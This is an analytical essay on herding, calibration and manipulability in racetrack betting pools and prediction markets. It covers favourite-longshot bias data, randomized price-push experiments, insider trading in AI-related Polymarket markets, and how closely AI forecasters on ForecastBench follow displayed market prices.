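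In real pools, early and late bettors probably differ somewhat in their beliefs. People who bet on the morning of a race may be there for fun, while those who bet in the last minute may have statistical models. The herding formula assumes that informed bettors hold the same average belief throughout the betting, so it counts any difference between early and late opinion as slow convergence.

The value of r also can't be read as the share of bettors who are informed, because in Mori and Hisakado's mapping it rises with both that share and λ, the strength of informed bettors' response to mispriced odds. An r of 0.244 requires only 12% of bettors to be informed if λ = 1, and only 5% if λ = 4. Large stakes make the number of informed people even harder to infer. JRA tickets cost 100 yen each (Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues, 2025, *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*),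 so someone who stakes 100,000 yen on a single decision presumably appears in the records as 1,000 votes.

An r of 0.24 is best read as a measure of how strongly the early odds moved towards their final values. It somewhat supports the idea that betting pools correct themselves slowly. It doesn't establish that three racegoers in four were copying, and it can't show whether the final odds were accurate.

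### Checking the odds against the winners

Testing whether the odds were right takes many race results. Suppose 400 horses each have a 20% win share. If the odds are right, about 80 should win, but chance will typically move that number up or down by eight, so the observed frequency of wins could easily be 18% or 22%. With 40,000 such horses, the typical error is only 0.2 percentage points.

Testing the odds on outsiders takes even larger samples. Among 400 horses with a 1% share of the betting pool, four should win if that share matches their true chance. A true chance of 0.7% would produce about three winners, too close to four to tell the difference. Among 40,000 horses, the expected counts are 400 and 280, a gap far larger than chance would explain. Racing can supply samples this large because thousands of similar races take place every year and each has a clear result within minutes.

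In *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors*, Griffith applied this method to 1,386 American races of 1947. After adjusting for the operator's cut, he multiplied the number of winners in each odds group by the payout. If the odds are accurate, the result should equal the number of starters. For example, if 600 horses would each return six times the stake, 100 of them should win, and 100 × 6 = 600. The result was too high for favourites, which won more often than their odds implied, and too low for outsiders, which won less often. The odds were accurate at a probability of about 16%. In races from August 1934, during the Depression, that figure was 18%, although bettors then had much less money.

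Green, Lee and Rothschild (2019), in *Parallax and Tax*, found the same pattern in 238,297 starts at 30 North American tracks between 2016 and 2018. The first two columns of the table come from their estimates. The other two show the returns converted into probabilities, using the average cut of 17%.

| Odds (profit per $1 staked) | Average return per $1 | Win share | Winning frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
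| 1 to 1 | $0.85 | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| 20 to 1 | $0.71 | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 1 | $0.53 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The error is never more than about one percentage point, so the favourite's win share is a safe estimate of its chance. For the 50-to-1 outsider, however, an error of 0.6 points means that the odds overstate its chance by more than half. The bias is therefore minor when judging whether something is likely, but serious when deciding whether a remote possibility is worth preparing for.

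The distinction between absolute and relative errors also helps reconcile findings from Japan. *Emergence of scale invariance and efficiency in a racetrack betting market* (Mori and Hisakado, 2009) compared win shares with results in 71,549 JRA races from 1986 to 2006 and found only tiny errors that followed no simple pattern. The most popular 0.4% of horses had slightly too little money on them, and the next 10% had slightly too much. Green and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found no favourite-longshot bias in Hong Kong, Japan or New Zealand.

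Hanyu and colleagues, however, found the bias in 894,127 observations from JRA races between 2004 and 2023. The average return on a 100-yen bet fell by 0.14 yen for every one-unit rise in the payout. On that estimate, a horse paying 100 times the stake returns about 14 yen less than one paying twice the stake. If the favourite returns 80 yen, the outsider returns 66, so the outsider has a 0.66% chance of winning when its win share is 0.8%. A gap that small is much easier to detect by comparing returns than by comparing probabilities.

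Prediction markets can also show the bias. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that purchases of longshots on Polymarket lost 36% on average by resolution, while purchases of favourites gained 1.9%.

### A public forecast that misleads early bettors

The size of the bias varies by track. At some of the 30 tracks, Green and colleagues found almost none, and a person who picked horses at random would have lost only the operator's cut. At others, the same person would have lost up to twice that. A general taste for long shots can't easily explain this difference, unless people with that taste tend to live near certain tracks.

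Green and colleagues blame the "morning line", a forecast of the odds that the track's oddsmaker publishes before betting opens. It doesn't formally affect payouts, but the betting odds start out close to it. The morning line also tends to avoid extreme odds. Horses with a morning line of 30 to 1 have an implied chance of about 3%, but only 83 of 7,869 (1.1%) won. Horses at 1 to 1 have an implied chance of about 40%, and 56% won.

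Tracks with less accurate morning lines also had a stronger bias in their final odds. The correlation between the morning line's error and the average return from random bets was −0.63, but the sample was only 30 tracks, which may differ in other ways. Inaccurate morning lines also can't explain every case of the bias, since Green and colleagues know of no morning lines outside North America, and Hanyu and colleagues still found a bias in Japan.

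Still, the American records suggest a kind of herding that the voting models leave out, in which bettors copy a published forecast instead of each other. Their bets look independent because they don't depend on the running odds, but they share the forecast's error, and adding more such bettors doesn't reduce it. A prominent forecast of when AI will reach some milestone could affect a market in the same way.

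### What late money corrects

Almost half the bets in the 2010 study arrived in the last nine minutes. These late bets could make the odds much more accurate if the bettors were informed, but would add little accuracy if most of them copied the odds. Mori and Hisakado tested this in their 2009 study by comparing the odds at several stages of betting with the winners of 3,250 races.

They measured how well the odds ranked the horses separately from how well the shares matched the winning frequencies. They measured ranking with an accuracy ratio, which is 0 if winners and losers are thoroughly mixed and 1 if every winner had a larger share than every loser. The final odds in the 2010 study scored 0.68, which means that a randomly chosen winner had a larger share than a randomly chosen loser about 84% of the time.

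| Average time before the start | Average votes in the pool | Ranking of the horses | Win shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 70 | Almost random | Money piled on a few horses |
| 7 hours | 2,300 | Improving | Roughly right overall, but the top 10% of horses had too much |
| 2 hours 48 minutes | 15,500 | Almost as good as it would get | Popular horses had too little |
| 2.5 minutes | 195,000 | Slightly better | Nearly right |

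The pool could thus rank the horses nearly three hours before the race, when about 6% of the eventual votes were in. At that stage the 30% of horses with the most money were still underbet and the other 70% overbet. Later bets hardly changed the order but shifted the pool towards the popular horses until the shares nearly matched the results. The shares had also been roughly right seven hours before the start and then got worse, so a pool that is close to calibrated can become less so.

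This pattern doesn't fit the simplest account of herding very well. Bettors who copy the existing split of money preserve chance errors, which should leave some favourites with too much money and others with too little. But the errors three hours before the race ran in one direction, and later money reversed them. Late bettors seem to have held different beliefs from early bettors, or to have acted on them differently.

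Betting in American pools also moved towards favourites. In a separate set of 6,500 races, Green and colleagues followed the live odds over the last half hour. The morning-line favourite's odds shortened and the longshot's lengthened, faster and faster as the start approached. Since the morning line understates favourites' chances, this late money made the odds more accurate, but it removed only part of the bias.

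Hanyu and colleagues found more direct evidence that late bettors know something. Among JRA horses with similar final odds, bets on those whose odds had fallen in the last five minutes returned more than bets on those whose odds had risen. A 10% fall went with an extra return of about 3.4 yen per 100 staked. At a final payout of ten times the stake, a horse with such a fall was about a third of a percentage point more likely to win than one whose odds hadn't moved. They found no such pattern for movements in earlier five-minute periods when they compared each period separately.

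Late bets therefore moved the odds in the right direction on average, but not far enough. Checking the odds by group can miss this error. Horses with a final share of 8% may win 8% of the time as a group, while the ones that late bettors favoured win slightly more often and the others slightly less. The final odds can thus be calibrated and still omit information that was visible in how they moved.

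Bettors could not easily have profited from this, because they learn the final odds only when it is too late to bet. Hanyu and colleagues calculated the return from spreading a stake across the horses in the same proportions as the money bet in the last five minutes. This strategy made a profit in 5.4% of races, compared with 3.9% for a stake spread in the same proportions as the earlier bets.

Some of their other results support Ottaviani and Sørensen's private-information explanation of the favourite-longshot bias. The bias was weaker on tracks in poor condition, where private information is presumably less reliable, and it may have reversed on the worst ones. It was also weaker in bets on which two horses would finish first and second, where the money is spread over many more outcomes.

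Unlike the other results, both the bias and the value of late movements were smaller when an unusually large share of the money came in the last five minutes. Hanyu and colleagues suggest that a late rush brings in people with weak information, who stay away from quieter races. This is a guess, since they can't observe who decided not to bet. Still, the result means that heavy last-minute trading isn't by itself a sign of expertise.

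The evidence that racetrack odds are well calibrated comes mainly from odds at the close of betting. People usually consult a market on an AI milestone months before its deadline, when its traders may still resemble the people who bet on a race in the morning.

### Computer-assisted bettors

In the United States, much of the late money now comes from computer programs. Daily Racing Form (2025) reported that computer-assisted betting is generally thought to make up 25% to 35% of the pari-mutuel market, though the share varies widely among tracks. The programs compare the live pools with their own estimates of each horse's chances and can place thousands of bets in the last update before the start.

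These programs react to the odds constantly, but they don't herd, because they bet on a horse when its share is too low, the behaviour λ describes. If programs supplied 30% of the money with λ = 1, r would be 0.6 even if everyone else copied. A few betting syndicates could therefore account for most of the correction in a pool with thousands of customers.

Discounts help the syndicates correct the odds. Green and colleagues describe how tracks return part of the operator's cut to customers who bet large amounts. With a cut of 17% and no discount, a horse with a 20% win share is worth backing only if its chance of winning is above 24.1%. With a hypothetical discount of ten cents per dollar staked, the threshold falls to 21.7%. The syndicates can then correct smaller errors, but they still leave alone any that are too small to be profitable.

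Fast betting can also distort the odds. Kurihara and Tutiya (2018), in *Efficiency in Micro-Behaviors and FL Bias*, simulated 14-horse races in which bettors agreed on each horse's chances and the odds updated once a minute. They based the timing of bets on about 2,000 Hong Kong races, where 35% of the money had been bet by 20 minutes before the start. When every later bettor chose the horse that offered the best value at the displayed odds, the final odds showed a strong favourite-longshot bias. The bias was weakest when bettors were only moderately selective.

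Kurihara and Tutiya don't fully explain the result, but their simulation clearly shows crowding. About 5% of the pool arrives in the final minute, and if all of it goes to one outsider with a 1% chance of winning, that horse finishes with at least 5% of the money. Real syndicates presumably anticipate one another and spread their bets, so the simulation exaggerates the problem. An order book largely avoids the problem because each purchase changes the price for the next buyer.

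It is hard to measure how much the programs bet. The economists Marshall Gramm and Nick McKinney used the share of money that arrived in the last update as a proxy, according to Thoroughbred Daily News' *Gramm-McKinney Study Shows Late CAW Activity in NY Pools is Growing*. They compared New York pools that restrict the programs with pools that don't, and found that this share rose sharply in the unrestricted pools between 2022 and 2024. The New York Racing Association replied, in a statement reported by Ross (2025) in *NYRA*, that a change in the betting system had affected the figures. The last update had grown from 10 seconds to 30, so it included more money. Gramm's revised estimates still showed an increase, but a smaller one, according to Thoroughbred Daily News.

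The New York association has closed its win pools to the programs two minutes before the scheduled start since July 2021, and in February 2026 it began closing its other pools to them one minute before the start, TrueNicks (2026) reported. An index of late odds changes in the exacta pools, where people bet on the first two horses in order, fell from 5.95 in January to 2.59 after the change, according to Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026).

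Steadier odds need not be more accurate, though customers may well prefer them. The index measures the average size of the odds changes across the field, as Horse Racing Nation's *CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules* explains, and does not depend on which horses won. If the missing bets had been moving the odds towards the horses' true chances, the index would have improved while the odds became less accurate. Testing this would require comparing winning frequencies before and after February 2026, over enough races to distinguish a real difference from chance.

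## Price shocks, insider trades and copied forecasts in prediction markets

Racing odds can be checked against race results, but a market on a distant AI milestone may run for years without an outcome to check. Researchers can learn something sooner by moving a price at random and watching how other traders respond. Trading records also contain possible signs of inside knowledge and copying, but these are harder to interpret because the trades weren't randomized.

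### What a random push shows

A price that has settled at 70% looks the same whether traders have information about the event or are following one another. An experimenter can tell the difference by buying enough Yes shares, without any new information, to push the price to 75%. Informed traders will think Yes is now too expensive and bet against it, while traders who follow the price will treat 75% as the new estimate.

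Suppose experimenters push some pari-mutuel pools up by 5 points and others down by 5, choosing at random, so that the two groups start 10 points apart. Under the herding formula for proportional copying, the expected gap shrinks in proportion to n<sup>−r</sup> as the pools grow, where r is the informed share.

| Informed share (r) | Gap after the pools double | After they quadruple | After they grow tenfold |
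|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the gap is still 7.1 points when the pools have quadrupled, r is about 0.25. This method avoids two weaknesses of the racetrack estimates. The pools pushed down serve as a comparison for the pools pushed up, so nobody has to guess where the odds are heading. If late bettors hold different beliefs from early ones, they move both groups of pools alike and the gap is unaffected. The result still measures corrective pressure rather than the number of informed bettors.

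Herders who always back the leader would produce a different pattern. If a push moves the price from 52% to 47%, the other side takes the lead and all the herders switch to it, so the price could fall further. A push from 80% to 75% doesn't change the leader, and its effect should fade quickly. Comparing pushes near 50% with pushes elsewhere would help show which kind of copying is happening.

### Temporary bets at the racetrack

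For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on racehorses and then cancelled them. He compared each horse with another that had similar odds before the bet. After he cancelled, any remaining difference in the betting on the two horses came from other people's reactions. His bets visibly moved the odds and seemed to draw a little extra money to the chosen horse, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant.

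Camerer's working paper (1996) concluded from this result that bettors had not mistaken the experimental bets for information. The published version instead concluded that some bettors had and others hadn't, and that the two groups' reactions roughly cancelled out.

The herding formula shows why we can't tell from the net effect whether some bettors copy the odds. When a horse's displayed share rises by one point, the chance that the next bet goes on it changes by 1 − r points, so if the chance doesn't change, r is about 1. But r is 1 both when everyone ignores the odds and when half the bettors copy them proportionally while the other half bet against mispricing with λ = 1.

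An r near 1 would also conflict with the estimate of about 0.25 from Japanese races, but Camerer's experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Suppose a bet raises a horse's share from 10% to 15%, and the pool grows by a tenth before the experimenter cancels it. With r = 0.25, copiers' bets would raise the horse's share by only about a third of a percentage point, which ordinary differences between two similar horses could hide.

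### Why order books need a different measure

The formula for betting pools depends on dilution, because old bets stay in the pool and a random push to the odds shrinks only as more money comes in. In an order book, a large buyer uses up the cheapest offers, and the price stays high only until someone posts more cheap offers.

*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) describes an extreme case from the 2004 US presidential election. On 15 October, a single investor's sales on the TradeSports exchange drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 within minutes. Five minutes after the sales began, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. A betting pool with only informed bettors would have to grow 44-fold to shrink a 44-point gap to one point.

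Trading volume is also the wrong measure of time for an order book, because a price can recover without further trades if traders post new offers, or stay the same while thousands of shares change hands. Every Yes contract has a matching No contract, so the contracts are always evenly split and there is no win share for a herder to copy. Herding in an order book has to mean something else, such as buying because the price has risen.

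Rhode and Strumpf also ran an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, during the 2000 presidential election. They made random investments totaling about 2% of all trading. The exchange had two markets tied to the candidates' vote shares, so they could trade in one and use the other as a control. Prices typically returned to their earlier level within a few hours, and the control market hardly moved, which suggests that traders didn't mistake the purchases for news about the election.

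### Pushing 817 prices on Manifold

Prices recovered much more slowly in the largest experiment of this kind. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi selected 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold and randomly pushed each price up 5 points, pushed it down 5 points or left it alone. They placed the bets between December 2023 and April 2024. Each market had at least ten traders, and no push cost more than 200 units of play money, worth about $2 in charitable donations.

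The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at 10 points and fell to about 7.5 after a week and 6.9 after 30 days. In the 771 markets that had not resolved after 60 days, it was 5.9 points. A small bet based on no information was therefore still shifting the typical forecast by about 3 points two months later.

Some markets recovered faster than others.

| Type of market | Part of the gap closed after a week | All other markets |
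|---|---|---|
| More trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| More traders | 33% | 17% |
| More comments | 31% | 16% |
| More trading since the market opened | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also warn that they didn't assign these characteristics at random, so a busy market may recover quickly for some other reason.

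Good calibration alone doesn't make a market's prices reliable. In the study, meaningless bets shifted Manifold's prices for weeks, even though those prices are generally well calibrated. Adding a random error of 3 points to a calibrated forecast raises its average Brier score by only 0.03², or 0.0009, far too little to notice in an ordinary track record. A market can therefore have a good track record even when small bets distort its prices, so a reader shouldn't make much of a 3-point move in a quiet AI question.

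In a follow-up between December 2024 and February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points in each of 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, at an average cost of $15.72. The initial 8-point gap fell to 5.9 points after one day and 4.6 after six. The gap closed faster than in the main experiment, perhaps because these markets were busier. Play-money markets with recent trading had recovered at about the same rate, so the prospect of real winnings may have made little difference.

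### What the slow recovery means

A push can last even if nobody copies it, so the persistence of the pushes does not measure the herding share. If a quarter of the gap closes in a week, the other three-quarters is not necessarily due to copying.

On Manifold, an automated market maker keeps the price where the last trade left it. If no one visits the market for a week, a price shock remains in full for that week, whatever traders believe. Even attentive traders may reverse only part of it, because betting against the new price costs money and adds risk. They stop when the remaining mispricing no longer justifies a larger bet.

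Rasooly and Rozzi simulated this with traders whose beliefs were evenly spread from 0 to 100%. In some simulations, the traders also moved their beliefs partway towards the market price.

| Number of traders | Weight on the market price | Part of the push eventually reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 40% |
| 11 | 0.6 | 26% |
| 11 | 1 | 0% |
| 61 | 0 | 82% |

A market that reverses 26% of a push could therefore have 11 traders who put a lot of weight on the price, or fewer traders who put none on it. The real markets had 27 traders on average when the experiment began. In the simulation without copying, a market of that size reverses roughly 60% of the push, while the real markets had reversed 41% after 60 days. The smaller reversal may mean that traders deferred somewhat to the price, but it would also occur if some traders had lost interest or if traders had different amounts of money.

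Fast recovery is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because traders can reject a particular price movement without knowing anything about the event. Markets with a matching question on Metaculus recovered about twice as fast as the others. Rasooly and Rozzi predicted this, because traders with an outside estimate have less need to learn from the price. However, automated programs do much of the trading on Manifold, and one that reset the price to the Metaculus figure would erase a random price shock within minutes. Such a program would still be following a crowd, the forecasters on Metaculus.

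AI was the most common topic in the experiment, with 103 of the 817 markets. Rasooly and Rozzi don't report a separate result for AI markets, but they published the topic labels, so others could calculate one. If AI markets vary about as much as the rest, the gap after a week would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. That would be enough to tell whether pushes persist in AI markets, but probably not whether they persist longer there than elsewhere.

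The effect of a push on Polymarket's or Kalshi's largest AI markets is harder to predict. They have more traders, which should speed up recovery. But a 5-point push there costs more, so it would take more money to undo, and traders might be more likely to think that whoever made it had information. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a push of a given size to last longer in very high-value markets. The election markets that Rhode and Strumpf studied recovered within hours, but those elections had constant news coverage and frequent polls, which distant AI milestones lack.

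### Signs of inside knowledge in AI markets

Random price shocks show how traders respond to trades that carry no information, whereas an insider trades already knowing the answer. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* excerpts a February 2026 Wired report that OpenAI had dismissed an employee who used confidential company information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades.

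Polymarket's ledger is public but lists traders only by wallet address. The financial data company Unusual Whales searched it for suspicious bets on OpenAI, looking at each account's age, trading history and stake size. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets since March 2023. The bets were on the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and on Sam Altman's job as chief executive. Two days after the board removed Altman in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet on his return, made more than $16,000 and never traded from it again.

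The most striking cluster of bets came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, when 13 wallets with no trading history staked a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Inside knowledge is a plausible explanation, but the ledger doesn't show how many people had it. One employee could have opened all 13 wallets to hide the size of the bet, a friend could have passed on a tip, or strangers could have noticed the first large purchase and copied it. Anywhere from one to all 13 of the bets could therefore have been based on inside knowledge.

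Other suspicious trades also came shortly before an announcement. The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. The company released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. These trades are weaker evidence of insider trading than the browser cluster, since the sums were small and some people will always guess a release date correctly.

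In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with fraud over bets on Polymarket. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on markets related to Google's confidential data and made about $1.2 million (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The bets concerned Google's search rankings, not AI capabilities. In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that the wagers fall outside US commodities law and that he traded from Switzerland on a foreign platform (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

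Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the engineer bet on the singer d4vd as the year's most-searched person even when the market price implied a chance near zero. If that is true, someone at Google could see the likely answer while the public price was almost completely wrong, so the existence of insiders doesn't mean that the price reflects what they know.

### Rules that may keep information out

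Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once presented informed trading as a benefit, saying that the platform creates a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market" (quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*). The platforms have since become stricter. Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026) reports on the company's referrals and on a soldier charged over bets on the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Tupikova's headline the following month was *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (2026).

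Kalshi bans insider trading. It also plans to make some traders in sensitive markets disclose where they work, and to open a channel for whistleblowers, according to 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026).

Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that the main US federal rule against fraud in these markets prohibits trading on non-public information only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. An independent researcher who runs private tests on a public model could therefore usually trade on the results, while an employee who had promised to keep the same results secret could not. Exchanges may set stricter rules.

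Stricter enforcement makes markets fairer to ordinary traders, but it probably also makes market prices less informative. If lab employees don't trade, the remaining bettors have to infer a release date from public hints. A reader who trusts an AI market because insiders might be trading in it should check whether the platform allows them to.

### Who could know about a distant capability

The suspicious AI trades all concerned facts that company insiders could know, usually within days of an announcement. An employee can know a release date because the company chooses it, but no one chooses when AI will first be able to do a difficult task, and even the researchers working on it may be badly wrong about the date.

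Milestones that a laboratory has reached but not announced fall between these cases. Someone who has seen an unreleased model score above 90% on FrontierMath still has to predict whether the company will release the model or publish its score before Polymarket's deadline. For a capability that no model has yet, employees may know about planned computing power, recent training results and research that outsiders haven't seen. This should improve their forecasts, but they still don't know the outcome, and colleagues who see the same internal results may make the same mistake.

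Employees would also have less reason to trade on distant milestones. Suppose Yes costs 40 cents. An employee who knows that the event will happen in two days can make 60 cents a share. Another employee, who correctly thinks that a milestone three years away has a 50% chance, can expect to make 10 cents a share, or about 8% a year, and will lose the whole stake half the time. A hundred suspicious wallets in release-date markets would therefore be weak evidence of the informed share in a market on AI capabilities in 2030.

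### Copying other people's trades

A public ledger lets anyone follow a successful trader. A program can monitor a wallet and repeat each of its purchases seconds later, without evaluating the question being bet on. In Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026), David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, warned that unusual bets on Polymarket are easy to see and that big traders and bots often copy them.

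His organisation had looked for wallets that staked at least $2,500 within an hour on an outcome priced at 35% or less. It found 556 whose owners opened an account, won such a bet, and then in many cases cashed out and disappeared. Of these, 152 did especially well in military markets, with a win rate of 97.2% and combined earnings of $8 million. Some of that success comes from the method, which selected wallets that had won. If 1,000 new accounts each made one bet at a fair price of 35%, about 350 would win by luck. But luck could hardly explain a win rate of 97% over many separate bets.

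This copying gives the first trader more influence, as does the deference to the market price described earlier. This happens whether the trader is an insider or was just lucky in the past, and the same burst of buying appears in both cases.

Price movements are also weak evidence of how many people caused them. One investor moved the 2004 election price by 44 points, and Rasooly and Rozzi moved small cash markets by 4 points for the price of a meal. When the price of an AI contract jumps, the number of wallets, the amount of money and the number of independent judgements involved can all be very different.

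Timing helps to identify copiers. Two wallets may buy the same contract on the same afternoon because their owners read the same news. If one wallet makes the same trade seconds after the other in 50 unrelated markets, copying is a much better explanation. This method misses people who copy slowly, and two programs that react to the same data can look like a leader and a follower.

### AI forecasters that can see the price

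AI systems now forecast many of the questions people bet on, and researchers can run the same system with and without the market price. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions on AI and many other topics from Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and the forecasting site INFER. Forecasters see each question's market price from ten days before their answers are due.

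In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used the benchmark's data to calculate the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price unchanged. Scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% gets 50. The last column shows the equivalent Brier scores for questions of average difficulty.

| Forecast | Benchmark score | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
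| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The displayed price, unchanged | 70.9 | 0.085 |

Without the price, the models did little better than a coin flip, and nearly all their accuracy came from it. The comparison covered 2,916 pairs of forecasts in 30 runs, and the price improved the score in 29 of the runs. Both forecasts in each pair were for the same question, so easier questions can't explain the gain.

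The baseline models evidently didn't copy the price exactly, because they would have scored higher if they had. If the price was calibrated, adding a random error of about 13 percentage points to it would have caused the same loss of accuracy. A crowd of such models would mostly repeat the market price, with some noise added.

The institute's own findings support this. According to Dominus, its original paper on the benchmark reported that the best-performing models all had access to the crowd's forecast on market questions, and that the best model without it was less accurate. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, but acknowledged that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially. Matching superforecasters also does not mean beating the displayed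 price. Of the 527 human and AI entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

Some entries look a lot like copies of the market prices. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, pointed to a model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In one anonymous entry near the top of the ranking, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price.

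A forecast close to the market price was not necessarily copied from it. Half of the market questions had a price within 5 points of 0 or 100%, where any competent forecaster would give a similar answer. Dominus also notes that outside teams don't publish what their systems saw. A system may have read the price in its instructions, looked up a newer one, or reached the same figure from the news. Only the baseline models ran both with and without the price, so only their results show the effect of seeing it.

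People can also see a price without simply copying it. The superforecasters had the same market prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". On the 57 of their market questions that have resolved, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market on the day the forecasts were due. The sample is small, but it suggests that they added some judgement of their own. Someone who checks the evidence and then agrees with the price contributes more than someone who copies it, although both submit the same number.

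### How to estimate the herding share directly

A forecasting platform could measure copying without deceiving anyone. It could show each person the median forecast of a randomly chosen group of earlier forecasters, rather than showing everyone the same crowd forecast. Some people would see 55% and others 65% on the same question, and both figures would be genuine. If the people who saw 65% then gave forecasts 6 points higher on average than those who saw 55%, the typical weight people gave the displayed number would be 60%.

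That average could come from a crowd in which everyone moves 60% of the way, or from one in which 60% of people copy exactly and the rest ignore the figure. To tell them apart, researchers would need to follow the same people over many questions. They could also ask only some participants for a private estimate first. In the laboratory betting pools described earlier, bettors who had to state probabilities used their clues better, so asking everyone would change the behaviour under study.

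Traders on a market may differ from people who forecast for points, so estimating copying on Polymarket or Kalshi would need random price pushes like Rasooly and Rozzi's, along with a record of every later order. Researchers can't tell from prices alone whether a market is full of copiers or nobody visits it. With orders, they can see whether an account tends to buy after an upward push, sell after it, or do neither. Because the direction of the push is random, news can't explain a consistent difference between an account's orders after upward and downward pushes.

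Individual accounts would be hard to classify. If a trader buys Yes 60% of the time after upward pushes and 40% after downward ones, detecting this reliably would take about 200 trades, and few people make that many in AI markets. Researchers could more easily estimate the average response for groups of similar accounts and weight each group by the money it trades. They would need the platform's help to link several wallets to one person.

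The number of suitable markets is another limit. Judging by Rasooly and Rozzi's results, it would take about 110 markets to measure the average gap after a week to within 2 or 3 points. But AI questions are closely related. A push on Google's chance of having the best model quickly affects Anthropic's, so ten contracts on the same contest can't count as ten separate experiments. The pushes would also have to come at different times, because the mix of traders may change as a deadline approaches or after a new model appears.

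The researchers would need permission first on a regulated exchange, since trades intended to move a price can look like manipulation. Manifold is an easier place to start. The researchers could use the 103 AI markets in Rasooly and Rozzi's data to get a first measure of how long random price shocks last on Manifold. Matching those shocks to the platform's trading history could show who traded with or against them.

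## How crowd forecasts of AI milestones have turned out

Randomly moving a market price can show how traders respond to it, but judging whether the price was accurate requires outcomes. Real-money markets have settled few questions about what AI can do, so most of the evidence on AI forecasts comes from play-money markets, forecasters who don't bet, and expert panels. The panels have mostly underestimated AI progress.

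### What traders bet on

For Asterisk magazine, Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, sorted through about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, most of them from January 2024 to early March 2026. He kept 6,797 that he thought could be useful to someone other than the bettors. They included dozens of AI markets. The markets about which laboratory would have the top model on a given date had drawn $25 million in volume, while markets on risks such as wars and bank failures had drawn $3.8 billion. The markets he considers useful now trade more than $25 million every two days.

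Bets on which laboratory leads are a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. Google could be priced at 70% whether every laboratory is progressing rapidly or not at all, as long as Google stays ahead. Many of these contracts also settle by Arena's popularity votes, which Schwarz doesn't consider a credible measure of quality. The Polymarket question on a 90% score on FrontierMath is about a capability, but by mid-May 2026 it had drawn only $66,253, or less than 0.3% of $25 million.

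People who want a forecast on a particular capability often find no market for it. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of general-interest questions.

### Whether more money buys more accuracy

Schwarz compared prices with outcomes 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled. Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, the more heavily traded ones were more accurate, but he found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. He suggests that the busiest short markets may attract people who bet for entertainment, and that experts take time to arrive. A large volume may also come from a few people who each stake thousands of dollars.

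The result is mildly encouraging for milestone questions, most of which run for longer than 90 days, but it covers all topics together and is only a correlation. Traders may prefer questions that are easy to follow in the news, which could also be easier to forecast. They can also bet heavily on questions that are hard to forecast. A Polymarket contract on whether the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic in 2026 drew about $14 million, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026), although researchers question how well such markets forecast outbreaks.

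In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) separates the effect of money from the choice of topic. Polymarket's records show which markets each wallet trades in, and winners tend to bet their winnings on the kinds of markets they already use. Suppose two traders take opposite sides of an election priced at 50%. One also bets on New York's weather and the other on Cleveland's basketball team. The election result is close to a coin toss, so chance decides whether the weather markets or the basketball markets get the extra money.

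These windfalls didn't affect accuracy in the short run, because they didn't move prices. Decker thinks the prospect of a large market may still lead people to build better forecasts over time. But the result suggests that new money from existing traders adds little accuracy, presumably because those traders know no more than they did before they won. A jump in an AI market's volume is therefore weak evidence that its price has become more accurate.

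### The record of the markets

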